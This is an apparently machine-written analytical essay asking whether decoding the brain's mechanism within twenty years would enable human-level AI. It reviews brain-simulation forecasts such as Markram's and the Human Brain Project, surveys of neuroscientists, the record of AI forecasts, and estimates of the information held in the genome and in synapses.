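# Would a mechanistic account of the brain within twenty years yield human-level cognition?

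## What the forecast claims and what its terms mean

Neuroscientists, who study the brain and the rest of the nervous system, understand single nerve cells fairly well and know roughly which regions of the brain matter for sight, speech or movement. They cannot yet explain how billions of cells together produce a sentence or a plan. According to one forecast, researchers will close that gap within about twenty years by working out the brain's internal language and its mechanism. Under the same forecast, even with this knowledge, nobody will be able to reproduce the works a creative person made. For example, a full account of how a composer's brain worked would not yield the composer's symphonies.

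These are separate claims. The claim about the mechanism has a date, so it can be checked when that date arrives. The claim about creative works concerns what a certain kind of knowledge is good for, and could be true even if nobody ever gained that knowledge. Neither claim mentions machines, but people tend to add them because an engineer who knew how the brain works would seem close to building a brain.

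*Decoding the Brain's Internal Language* (Testard-Vaillant, 2019), an article in the magazine of the French national research agency CNRS, contains a close match for the claim about the mechanism. In it, Testard-Vaillant interviewed the two editors of a book on the challenges facing neuroscience over the next twenty years. One of them, Bernard Poulain, listed among those challenges deciphering the "neural code", which he described as the internal language of the brain, but he did not predict that anyone would finish the task by 2039. He hoped it would lead to new brain-machine interfaces and to computing and robotics inspired by the brain, which fall well short of a machine that thinks as well as a person. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2009), in *Decoding the Brain*, did predict success, within his lifetime or soon after.

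Another psychologist, Robert Epstein, came near the claim about creative works when he wrote in *The empty brain* that scientists will never find a copy of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a brain. His reason was that brains don't store memories at all, but the forecast doesn't require so strong a claim. Even if a brain stores every note of the symphony, a general account of how brains store notes wouldn't tell us which notes it stores. None of these people made the whole forecast, so it can't rest on anyone's authority.

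The forecast raises three questions. Can neuroscientists reach such an account in about twenty years? Would it be enough to build a machine with human-level cognition? Is it necessary for building one? Answering yes to any of these leaves the others open. Neuroscientists could produce the account on time, and engineers could still be unable to supply the computing power or the years of experience that a brain needs before it can do much. The account could also be enough but unnecessary, if engineers found another way to build such a machine.

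Some people do think that progress in AI requires understanding. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a computational neuroscientist (someone who studies the brain through mathematical models) put general AI fifty or more years away. The neuroscientist wanted better hardware and systems that learn while acting in the world, but complained more fundamentally that engineers train networks without knowing what goes on inside them, and that a field that works this way gets stuck when it meets an obstacle. The interviewer replied that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind kept getting unexpected results anyway. The missing knowledge in this exchange is mainly about artificial networks rather than brains. Research into how trained artificial networks perform their computations is called interpretability, and an engineer might need a great deal of it and no neuroscience.

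### Nerve cells and their numbers

Neurons are the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. A neuron collects signals on branching arms called dendrites. If those signals excite it enough, it fires a spike, a sharp pulse of electricity that runs down a long fibre called the axon. At the far end, the spike makes the cell release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a tiny gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse.

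Almost everything beyond that outline varies from cell to cell, as the scientists in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* stress. Some neurons pass electric current to their neighbours without the chemical step, and some have axons that reach from the base of the spine to the big toe. Chemicals called neuromodulators spread more slowly and widely than ordinary neurotransmitters and shift the behaviour of whole regions over seconds to minutes.

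Synapses also change with use, a property called plasticity. The psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger when they are used and weaker when they are not. Poulain, in the interview with Testard-Vaillant, went further, saying that learning builds new connections and reshapes the brain's circuits rather than putting information into ready-made ones. Learning therefore changes the brain physically, whereas an ordinary computer can load a new program without changing its wiring.

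The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 6,700 synapses, and a fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025). A mouse has something like 70 million neurons. For the human brain, Quanta Magazine gives the usual figures of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Poulain used older, rounder figures of 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses, so even experts' counts of synapses can differ tenfold. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asks whether anyone really knows the number of neurons, but on any of these figures a human brain has at least 600,000 times as many as a fly's. It also has more synapses per neuron, well over 1,000 on average, compared with about 360 in the fly and 22 in the worm.

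A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map shows which cells touch, but very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a cell fires. It also records the brain at only one moment, although a living brain keeps rewiring itself.

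### What would count as knowing the mechanism

The "internal language" in the forecast is the neural code, which is the relation between the activity of nerve cells and what that activity represents or causes. A simple example is a neuron in maggots that fires faster the further the body stretches. Anyone who knows this can work out the amount of stretch from the firing rate. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that this single neuron has 130 inputs and 200 outputs.

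Nobody has a comparable key for thoughts, and the neural code may turn out to be a large family of codes rather than a single one. Neurons carry information in the rate, strength and pattern of their signals, and different cells do it differently. Discover's *The Myth of Mind Control* likens the neural code to a computer's machine code, the basic instructions underlying every program. The comparison is useful, but it suggests one uniform system.

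Researchers can use a code without understanding much of it. Decoding means inferring from recorded brain activity what a person perceives, says or intends. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (June 2026) reported that a team recorded single neurons in people holding conversations and used machine-learning models to predict the grammar, meaning and context of the spoken sentences from the recordings. Such a model captures a dependable link between firing and words, but it need not contain any account of how the brain picks the words. The neuroscientist Kate Jeffery illustrates this with Martians who try to understand humanity from the complete works of Shakespeare. They record the place of every letter on every page, then return to Earth and admit that they are still not sure they understand people at all.

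The Martians lack a mechanistic account. Such an account of a brain, or of any other system, describes the parts, what each does and how together they produce the behaviour. How much it has to contain depends on the level at which it describes the system. The neuroscientist David Marr, who developed the standard division into levels with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s, asked what a system computes, what procedure it uses and what hardware it runs on. Edelman (2017), on how brains compute language, starts from Marr and Poggio's 1977 paper as the consensus view in the cognitive sciences.

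Marr used a cash register as his example. It computes addition, which is the right operation for a shop because the total should not depend on the order in which the goods are rung up, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The procedure might be the one children learn at school, adding column by column from the right and carrying digits as needed. A machine that stores numbers in binary uses a different procedure to reach the same total. The hardware might be brass gears, a silicon chip, or a shopkeeper with a pencil.

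A person can have a thorough account at one of these levels and know next to nothing at the others. A customer knows that the till adds but may have no idea how, and a technician with a perfect wiring diagram of the chip could fail to notice that it adds if given no hint about shops or sums. Similarly, a finished connectome with every molecule labelled would be a thorough account of the brain's hardware. A theory that vision recovers the shapes of objects from patterns of light would be a useful account of what is computed, but an engineer would still have to invent the method. The procedure is probably the most valuable of the three for someone who wants to build a mind, because it can move to other hardware, but it is also the hardest to work out from recordings or anatomy.

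The claim that "researchers will know the mechanism" could come true at one level and fail at another, and neuroscientists do not agree on which level they are aiming for. Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Centre for the Unknown told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, that understanding would mean assigning definite computations to at least the major brain systems and having some grasp of how those systems interact. Jeff Lichtman, who maps connectomes at Harvard, told Nautilus that the word "understanding" "has to undergo an evolution", and asked whether anyone understands New York City. Emily Murphy, one of twelve researchers whom the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre asked whether science will ever understand the brain, doubts that any single human brain could take it all in. Her doubt does not seem to rule out a mechanistic account, since an account can be stored partly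 in databases and computer models without any one person knowing all of it.

Paton also proposed "can we build one?" as a test of understanding. He did not require an exact replica, since a builder might leave out much of the biology and still get a good share of the behaviour. Adopting this test, though attractive, would settle the question of sufficiency by definition, because an account that did not let people build a brain would not count as understanding. The definition of a mechanistic account given above does not require being able to build a brain, so whether such an account would make that possible remains an open question.

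### Rules, contents and copies

"How the brain works" could refer to two different things. One is the learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes a brain or an artificial network. The other is learned content, which is what a particular brain or network has stored through its own experience. The perceptron, a learning machine that the US Navy unveiled in 1958, illustrates the difference. It gave each of its connections a weight, a number for how much that input counted, and adjusted the weights according to whether its predictions were right. The adjustment procedure is the learning rule, and the resulting weights are the learned content, which would have been different with different training.

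Someone can know a learning rule perfectly and still not understand what it produces. Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, discusses a circuit of just 37 logic gates produced by artificial evolution, a simple process of varying circuits, keeping the ones that do better, and repeating. The winning circuit did a job that looked impossible with so few parts. Some of its transistors were not working as on/off switches, and the design behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes guesses that a good physicist could get a vague idea of the main points, but that some details might have no better explanation than a simulation. If 37 gates can be that hard to understand, the learned content of a human brain may stay opaque long after someone has written down the learning rule.

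The distinction between a learning rule and learned content bears on both halves of the forecast. A learning rule might be short and much the same in everyone, which makes twenty years seem less implausible. Learned content is vast and differs from one person to the next, and if a composer's unwritten symphony exists anywhere, it is in that content. A mechanistic account would also have to cover the wiring that a newborn has from evolution rather than experience, which is neither a learning rule nor learned content.

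Copying a brain would avoid these problems. A brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli and colleagues also require an emulation to reproduce the internal causes of the brain's outputs, down to some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a mere simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might capture the writer's style and opinions well. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain of the person who wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

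Someone could in principle emulate a brain without understanding much of it, as a scribe can copy a text in a language they cannot read. The copy would include the learned content as well as the rule, so the forecast's limit on creative works would not apply to it as it does to a general theory. A digital twin is a more modest model, trained on recordings from one brain or brain region to predict how it will respond to new input. It may predict well even if its internal workings are quite unlike the original's. Brain-inspired AI is even further from emulation, since its designers take a principle from brain science and copy no particular brain.

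### Human-level cognition

Human-level cognition means performance at least as good as a person's across the range of tasks people do with their minds. A program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. The interviewer in *Interview with cvgig* used a similar standard, a system with the cognitive capacities to replace all current jobs, whether or not anyone chose to replace them. Jobs are a reasonable proxy, though people also use their minds to raise children and settle quarrels.

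Others prefer to define human-level cognition by likeness to people, which changes the answers. Cobb told Quanta Magazine that today's AI systems "do not understand anything" and that a maggot knows the world in a way no computer does. That ranking would be bizarre as a measure of performance, but it is at least arguable as a measure of likeness, since the maggot has neurons and learns from its own surroundings. Similarly, an exact emulation of a mouse could not do a tax return, but it would be far more brain-like than any chatbot.

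Likeness to the brain is also hard to measure, because two systems can be alike at one of Marr's levels and unlike at the others. Mechanical and electronic cash registers, for example, both add up prices but work differently. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), one researcher says modern AI is more like the brain than people suppose, at least for some tasks, while another objects that computers only execute algorithms and have no goals of their own. Both could be right. A worse problem is that requiring likeness would settle whether brain science is necessary before any evidence comes in. If a machine counts as human-level only when it works the way a brain does, nobody could certify one without knowing how a brain works.

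Defining human-level cognition by performance leaves the matter open. It also makes the forecast's limit on creative works somewhat less serious. A machine would have to write music as well as people do, but it would not have to produce a particular dead composer's symphonies, since even Mozart could not have written out a Haydn quartet he had never heard.

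## Dated forecasts about understanding the brain and how they turned out

People have predicted for decades that the brain would be explained, usually without naming a year. A few named a year or staked something on the outcome, and their record gives some idea of how much to trust a twenty-year forecast.

### Kurzweil and Markram

In a video that The Scientist's *Speaking of Science* quoted in about 2011, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil said that by 2029 researchers would have reverse-engineered, modelled and simulated every region of the brain. He expected this work to supply the methods for machines with "the subtlety and suppleness of human intelligence".

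Three years remain, and the outcome depends partly on what counts as modelling a region. By a generous standard, Kurzweil counted two dozen regions of the human brain as already modelled and simulated, according to UPI's *Expert* (2008). If those models count, someone could probably declare the rest finished by 2029 too. By a stricter standard, the forecast seems set to fail. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* lists simulations of entire small nervous systems and of simplified mammal-scale brains, which fall far short of covering every region of a human brain.

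In the TED talk *A brain in a supercomputer*, Henry Markram (2009), a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said that his team could build a brain "within 10 years" and that, if it succeeded, it would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience. He directed Blue Brain, a project that simulated a piece of rodent brain on an IBM supercomputer. He described fifteen years of cataloguing neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain. His team had turned tens of thousands of them into digital models and assembled a neocortical column, a small module that he said the human brain repeats about a million times. A handful of equations described the neurons' activity. Simulating each neuron took roughly the computing power of one laptop, and the supercomputer did the work of 10,000 laptops. Exactly ten years after the talk, Orbiter (2019) reported that Markram had not succeeded.

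By Markram's own figures, at one laptop per neuron, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would have taken more than eight million machines like his. He also mentioned in passing that his team had not trained the column to represent anything in particular. It had the typical wiring of a piece of cortex but none of what an animal learns from experience, and he did not explain where a simulated human would get that learning.

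Researchers building brain simulations disagreed about what counted as one. A few months after the talk, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, and won a major computing prize for it. Markram disputed the claim in an open letter to IBM, as Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reported. A forecast that "we will simulate a brain" is hard to score if experts can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it has come true.

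### The Human Brain Project

Markram then founded the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 as one of two flagship research programmes. He said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* described the goal as a complete simulation of the human brain and likened it to a flight simulator. In 2012 the project described its aim more carefully, without committing to a simulated brain by 2023. It aimed to lay the technical foundation for a new kind of computer-based brain research, which would help a wider community towards new understanding, new treatments and brain-like computing.

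The project brought together about 500 scientists. It was promised €1 billion but received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

The Human Brain Project ran into trouble within a year. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought, memory and perception, and a network of 18 laboratories left as a result. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest to the European Commission, and Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) put the number above 500 a few days later. The letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), nevertheless called the project's goal noble and said it deserved significant collective investment.

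The neuroscientists who threatened to boycott the Human Brain Project objected to its opaque decisions and thought scientists needed to do much more basic research before a simulation of the brain could be useful. Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist in Portugal who supported the protest, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project was a narrow computing effort without "a realistic plan for understanding brain function". This objection is serious because a simulation with the wrong rules for its synapses will still produce electrical activity, and someone who doesn't know what the activity is supposed to accomplish has few ways of noticing the mistake. Markram answered that controversy is natural when science takes a new direction, and that some neuroscientists were not ready to unite behind a single vision. A committee of independent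 specialists largely agreed with the critics. It told the project to sharpen its goals and bring cognitive neuroscience back, and in February 2015 the board replaced the executive committee.

By the end, the researchers had mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and identified six previously unknown ones in the prefrontal cortex. They had modelled CA1, a part of the hippocampus that matters for memory, with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They had also built personal brain models for people with epilepsy, and a clinical trial recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals to test whether these models help surgeons locate the source of seizures. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 3,137 publications. Much of the data and software went into EBRAINS, an online platform for other scientists.

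Nobody simulated a human brain. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who belonged to the project, told Scientific American that he saw only "bits of the brain". Fred Wolf, who left after signing the letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. But an expert panel that assessed the decade for the European Commission reached a strongly positive verdict, quoted in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. The panel praised the atlases, the medical models and the new research community. It was judging a research programme, and its praise seems reasonable on those terms. The forecast of "a simulated human brain within a decade" still failed twice, in 2019 and 2023.

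Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who took no part in the project, suspected that it would never have won its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". If so, the date was chosen partly to raise money, and missing it is weaker evidence of what neuroscientists privately believed.

### The brain's language and a case of wine

Marcus predicted that scientists would decode the brain's language within his lifetime "or soon thereafter", with no specific year, so the prediction can't be proved wrong for some time yet. He based it partly on new genetic tools that let researchers make single neurons fire or light up on demand, whereas each point in a 2009 brain scan combined signals from tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. He also cited rapid improvements in computers and the huge databases that laboratories had begun to share. He thought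 better techniques would not be enough without a theorist like Francis Crick, who helped work out how genes encode proteins.

Marcus also expected the brain to build thoughts from reusable pieces, as language does. A monkey's brain seems to set the direction of its arm by averaging hundreds of neurons, each tuned to a slightly different angle. Marcus argued that this can't work for thoughts, because no brain could reserve one population of neurons for "my flight leaves at 11:58" and another for 11:59.

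Researchers have since found something similar for faces, though a face is very different from a flight time. Doris Tsao of the University of California, Berkeley, can identify the face a monkey is looking at from the activity of 205 neurons, each tuned to a feature such as the distance between the eyes. The physicist-turned-neuroscientist Larry Abbott told Finkel, in *So, do we understand the brain yet?*, that a few years earlier he would have said nobody would ever do this. Tsao was less impressed, and called what neuroscientists know about the brain, including her own work, "trivial".

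The neuroscientist Christof Koch made a more precise wager in Bremen in 1998, when he bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. The signature had to be a small set of neurons with a few intrinsic properties, probably fewer than ten, such as a firing pattern or the activity of certain genes. Both men later forgot the exact terms, but Per Snaprud, a journalist who had interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet, found his tape of the interview and published the wording in New Scientist (2018).

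Koch had moved to integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a whole network combines information. In 2018 he argued that the internal wiring of a region at the back of the cortex would qualify under his bet with Chalmers. Chalmers replied that this was a property of a network, not of particular neurons, and Koch admitted that he was unlikely to win.

Koch and Chalmers settled the bet in New York in June 2023. That evening, researchers presented a test of integrated information theory against a rival, global workspace theory, in which a signal becomes conscious when the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. They had shown faces, letters and shapes to 256 volunteers and recorded their brains by three methods. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, as integrated information theory predicts, but other results favoured global workspace theory,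 according to The New York Times (2023). Koch needed "clear" evidence to win, and Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* reports that he conceded it was not. He handed over the wine and offered a new bet for 2048, which Chalmers accepted.

Koch's bet is hard to interpret as evidence about progress in understanding the brain's mechanism. He needed only a reliable marker of consciousness, which is much less than an explanation of it. But consciousness may be the hardest problem in the field, and neuroscientists could work out how memory and speech operate without understanding consciousness any better.

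| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christof Koch | 1998 | A few special neurons mark consciousness | 2023 | Lost; new bet runs to 2048 |
| Markram | 2009 | A simulated human brain | 2019 | Missed |
| Marcus | 2009 | Scientists decode the brain's language | His lifetime or soon after | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | About 2011 | Every brain region reverse-engineered and simulated | 2029 | Open, but unlikely |
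| Human Brain Project, as Markram presented it | 2013 | A human brain simulated cell by cell | 2023 | Missed |

### Azoff's conditional

Eitan Michael Azoff, an AI technology analyst, gives no date for his forecast. He thinks people will build AI that surpasses them once they decipher the neural code, which he describes as how the brain encodes sensory input and moves information around to think, learn and solve problems. Neuroscience News' *Unlocking the Brain’s “Neural Code” Could Lead to Superhuman AI* sets out his reasons.

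Part of the argument is that once engineers know how the brain does its work, they can do the same work in machines with more capacity and speed. Evolution had to fit the brain into a skull and run it on food, but engineers have neither constraint. On this reasoning, human ability is just the point biology happened to reach, and there is no particular reason a machine using the same code would be limited to it.

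Azoff would model visual processing first and use it to reproduce visual thinking, because our ancestors could think visually before they had language. He sees current AI, by contrast, as resting on language models. He speculates that visual thinking would give a machine a simple form of consciousness, the kind people have when absorbed in a task and not thinking about themselves. This helps animals plan, predict events and recall relevant past ones, and he expects it to do the same for the machine.

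The engineering argument is the stronger of the two and does not depend on the speculation about consciousness. But it assumes that the neural code is the main thing missing. It also gives no timetable, since "once we crack the neural code" could mean 2040 or never.

### What neuroscientists expect

People who make public promises have something to promote, but surveys also reach the rest of the field. The most useful survey here, reported in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), collected responses from 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

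They asked by which year someone would have made a whole brain emulation of at least one worm, one mouse and one human. An emulation counted only if nobody could tell it from the original by its behaviour. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident it would have happened. The median answers were as follows.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
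|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical respondent therefore gives even odds of emulating a worm within the next twenty years, about a one in ten chance of emulating a mouse, and a lower chance of emulating a human. The date for a human is rough because the survey's answer options jumped from 2095 to 2125. Only about a tenth of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10%.

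These are not dates for a mechanistic account, which could arrive well before or well after a working copy. The questions about memory are closer to the neural code. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that lasting memories consist mainly of changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, but they did not agree on which physical details hold the information. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics, where three letters of DNA are known to specify one building block of a protein, while nobody can name the equivalent unit for a memory.

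Respondents also estimated the chance that an ideally preserved dead brain would retain enough information to decode at least some of its long-term memories. The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and 10%. Respondents in both groups tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them. Memory specialists gave lower estimates than the others, 30% against 50%, although the difference could be due to chance.

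Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for brain emulation replied in disproportionate numbers. I am more worried about the long horizons, because nobody has a track record of making forecasts for years as distant as 2125.

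The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025) has a much smaller sample, the twelve neuroscientists whose definitions of understanding differed so much. None of them gave a year. Megha Sehgal of the University of California, Los Angeles, did not expect any reasonable person to claim in her lifetime that the brain was understood, since researchers barely understand how a single neuron computes. Arjun Bharioke of the Institute of Molecular and Clinical Ophthalmology in Basel said that scientists lack even general rules for guessing what a given circuit of neurons will do. Mark Walton of Oxford doubted that brain science would ever help much to explain how great novels and films come about, which is consistent with the forecast's limit on creative works.

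Many of the most pessimistic answers, though, were about understanding the brain completely, down to every gene and protein. Peter Dayan of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics put the chance of that at essentially zero, but hoped that in the medium term scientists would know enough to make predictions in psychiatry and design treatments. Dileep George, an AI researcher with a background in brain-inspired models, thought understanding would require a machine with human flexibility and common sense, plus a detailed map from that machine to the brain's circuits. He declined to give a date, partly because people, possibly including him, keep leaving this work for easier rewards in the AI boom.

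### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts about machines used to be just as scattered. For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked technologists and other thinkers when computers would be as capable as the brain. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber said "soon". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who changed the question to also require consciousness, said well over a hundred years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found a few decades credible. The economist Robin Hanson predicted about a century if researchers managed to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if they didn't. Kurzweil repeated his forecast of 2029.

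More recent forecasts include numbers that can be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of them. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, expected far too little AI progress. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

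Some forecasts missed by a wide margin. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted less progress, but models reached 94% by September. In December 2024 the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

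The errors ran in different directions. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in its survey was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, respondents predicted 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on a cybersecurity test, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Many groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, but a reasonably well-informed crowd forecasting one year ahead did fine.

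### Too early about brains, too late about machines?

The two records seem to point in opposite directions, since Markram and Koch expected too much of brain science and most forecasters expected too little of AI. The same contrast appears within individual people's forecasts. Kurzweil gave the same year for his brain and machine forecasts, and the machine forecast is far closer to coming true. In 2009 Marcus was hopeful about decoding the brain, but in 2017 he predicted that machines would need another 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. According to Todd, Marcus also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that anticipated AI's recent progress in mathematics. Differences in temperament between forecasters can't explain the contrast here, because each case involves a single person, but there are only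 two such cases.

The rest of the comparison is lopsided. We remember Markram's hologram because it was a spectacular promise that failed, and nobody has collected the dated predictions that ordinary neuroscientists made in 2009. The AI figures, by contrast, come largely from panels that answered fixed questions before the results were in. A fairer match for Markram is the head of an AI company, who also has to raise money and tends to predict things too early. Markram's error is still larger. Company leaders' six-month forecasts took eighteen months at worst, while Markram's ten years have already become seventeen, and the median answer in the 2024 survey of neuroscientists implies a total of more than a hundred.

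Ordinary neuroscientists have made hardly any forecasts that can be scored yet. The earliest date in their survey is 2035, and that is only the 10% mark for a worm. The best evidence about their judgement is probably the 2014 protest, when hundreds of them said that the Human Brain Project was on the wrong track. They were right about the simulation. Brain science has also sometimes beaten expectations. Abbott did not think anyone would decipher the brain's code for faces, and the Allen Institute says that people long thought it impossible to reconstruct a functional wiring diagram of part of a mouse's visual cortex. Researchers have now done both.

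The comparison also depends on the period chosen, and Todd's eighteen months fell in a stretch of unusually fast progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A comparison starting there would make AI forecasters look as rash as Markram. The targets also differ, because a benchmark has a score that shows progress as soon as it happens, whereas "understanding the brain" has no agreed endpoint and a sceptic can always ask for more.

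People who promise a working brain by a particular year have a poor record, and the broader field doesn't expect one within two decades. But nobody has gathered the sample needed to show that brain forecasts in general predict dates that are too early.

One reason to treat the neuroscientists' long dates with some caution is that they gave them in the autumn of 2024, just before the AI researchers predicted that a famous open problem in mathematics would be solved in about 2054, which now looks nearly thirty years too late. If AI can speed up mathematics that much, it may also speed up the parts of brain science that resemble mathematics. Ethan Scott, who records the whole brains of young zebrafish at the University of Melbourne, told Finkel that collecting data used to be the difficulty but that his field is now "flooded" with it. He said progress would depend on working with theoreticians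 and mathematicians. AI could supply a good deal of that help, but someone still has to slice the tissue, keep the animals alive and run the experiments, and faster analysis doesn't speed up those jobs.

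## Whether knowing how the brain works is enough to build a mind

Suppose neuroscientists have a mechanistic account of the human brain by 2046, sooner than they forecast. An engineer who knew the brain's starting structure and learning rule could build both into a machine and let it learn from experience, without copying any particular person's memories. Children don't inherit their parents' memories either. They start with a brain that their genes have partly wired, and a learning rule shapes the rest through years of experience. Most of them grow into adults who can follow an argument and hold down a job.

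In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of simulating an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain contained rather little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make it easier to program. In *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, Ganapati reports a similar view from Kurzweil, who said that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone gave it knowledge and training.

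This argument works only if the mechanistic account covers the brain's procedures as well as its wiring. It also assumes that a mind doesn't depend on living tissue, and that engineers can give an artificial mind enough computing power and a good enough upbringing.

No one could derive *Middlemarch* from a general account of how the brain works, even though the novel's text takes up less than two megabytes. The novel depended on what George Eliot had read, translated and lived through, and on whatever was unusual in her genes.

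Deriving the novel would require Eliot's genome and a record of everything that reached her senses for half a century. Even that might not be enough, because chance plays a part in how brains work, so a second Eliot with the same genes and the same life could have written a different book. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) point out in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* that a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter when a spike arrives.

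AI companies are in a similar position with their own models. Their engineers wrote the learning rule, so they know it exactly, but they can't predict what a model will learn without training it on the data. So the two halves of the forecast are compatible.

### What the genome and the synapses can hold

The inherited part could be very small. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because it is one of four possibilities, which makes about 775 megabytes in total. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses and the strength of each one holds about 4.7 bits, the strengths together hold about 59 terabytes, or about 76,000 times as much as the genome.

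The figure of 4.7 bits comes from Bartol and colleagues, who used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus. They looked for pairs of synapses connecting the same axon to the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so a precise learning rule ought to leave them equally strong. The researchers judged strength by the size of the dendritic spine, the small knob on which the synapse sits, and found that paired spines varied in volume by only about 8%. Across the whole sample, the largest spine had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Within that range, an ideal observer could tell apart about 26 sizes 69% of the time, and specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gave 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

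This estimate rests on only about 20 pairs of spines from one region of the rat brain. A reanalysis by Samavat and colleagues, *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), used a different statistical method and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. That would lower the total to 51 terabytes at the most optimistic compression, which hardly changes the comparison. The number of synapses matters more, since Ganapati's figure of 220 trillion for the cortex alone would more than double the total.

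The calculation also leaves out which neurons each synapse connects. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, includes the identities of the two neurons and the synapse's location and geometry in what a full record would have to store. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) gives an upper bound of log₂ *n* bits for the location of a new synapse that could grow on any of *n* targets. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 36 bits. A real axon can only reach dendrites that it passes, but a choice among just 10,000 candidates would still hold about 13 bits, nearly three times as much as the synapse's strength.

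| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits | 775 megabytes |
| Strength of every synapse | 100 trillion × 4.7 bits | 59 terabytes |
| Target neuron of every synapse, if any neuron were possible | 100 trillion × 36 bits | About 450 terabytes |

The genome therefore can't contain a list of the brain's connections. A newborn's wiring must come from much more compact instructions, along with some chance. This gives some reason to hope that the brain's general principles are few enough to discover.

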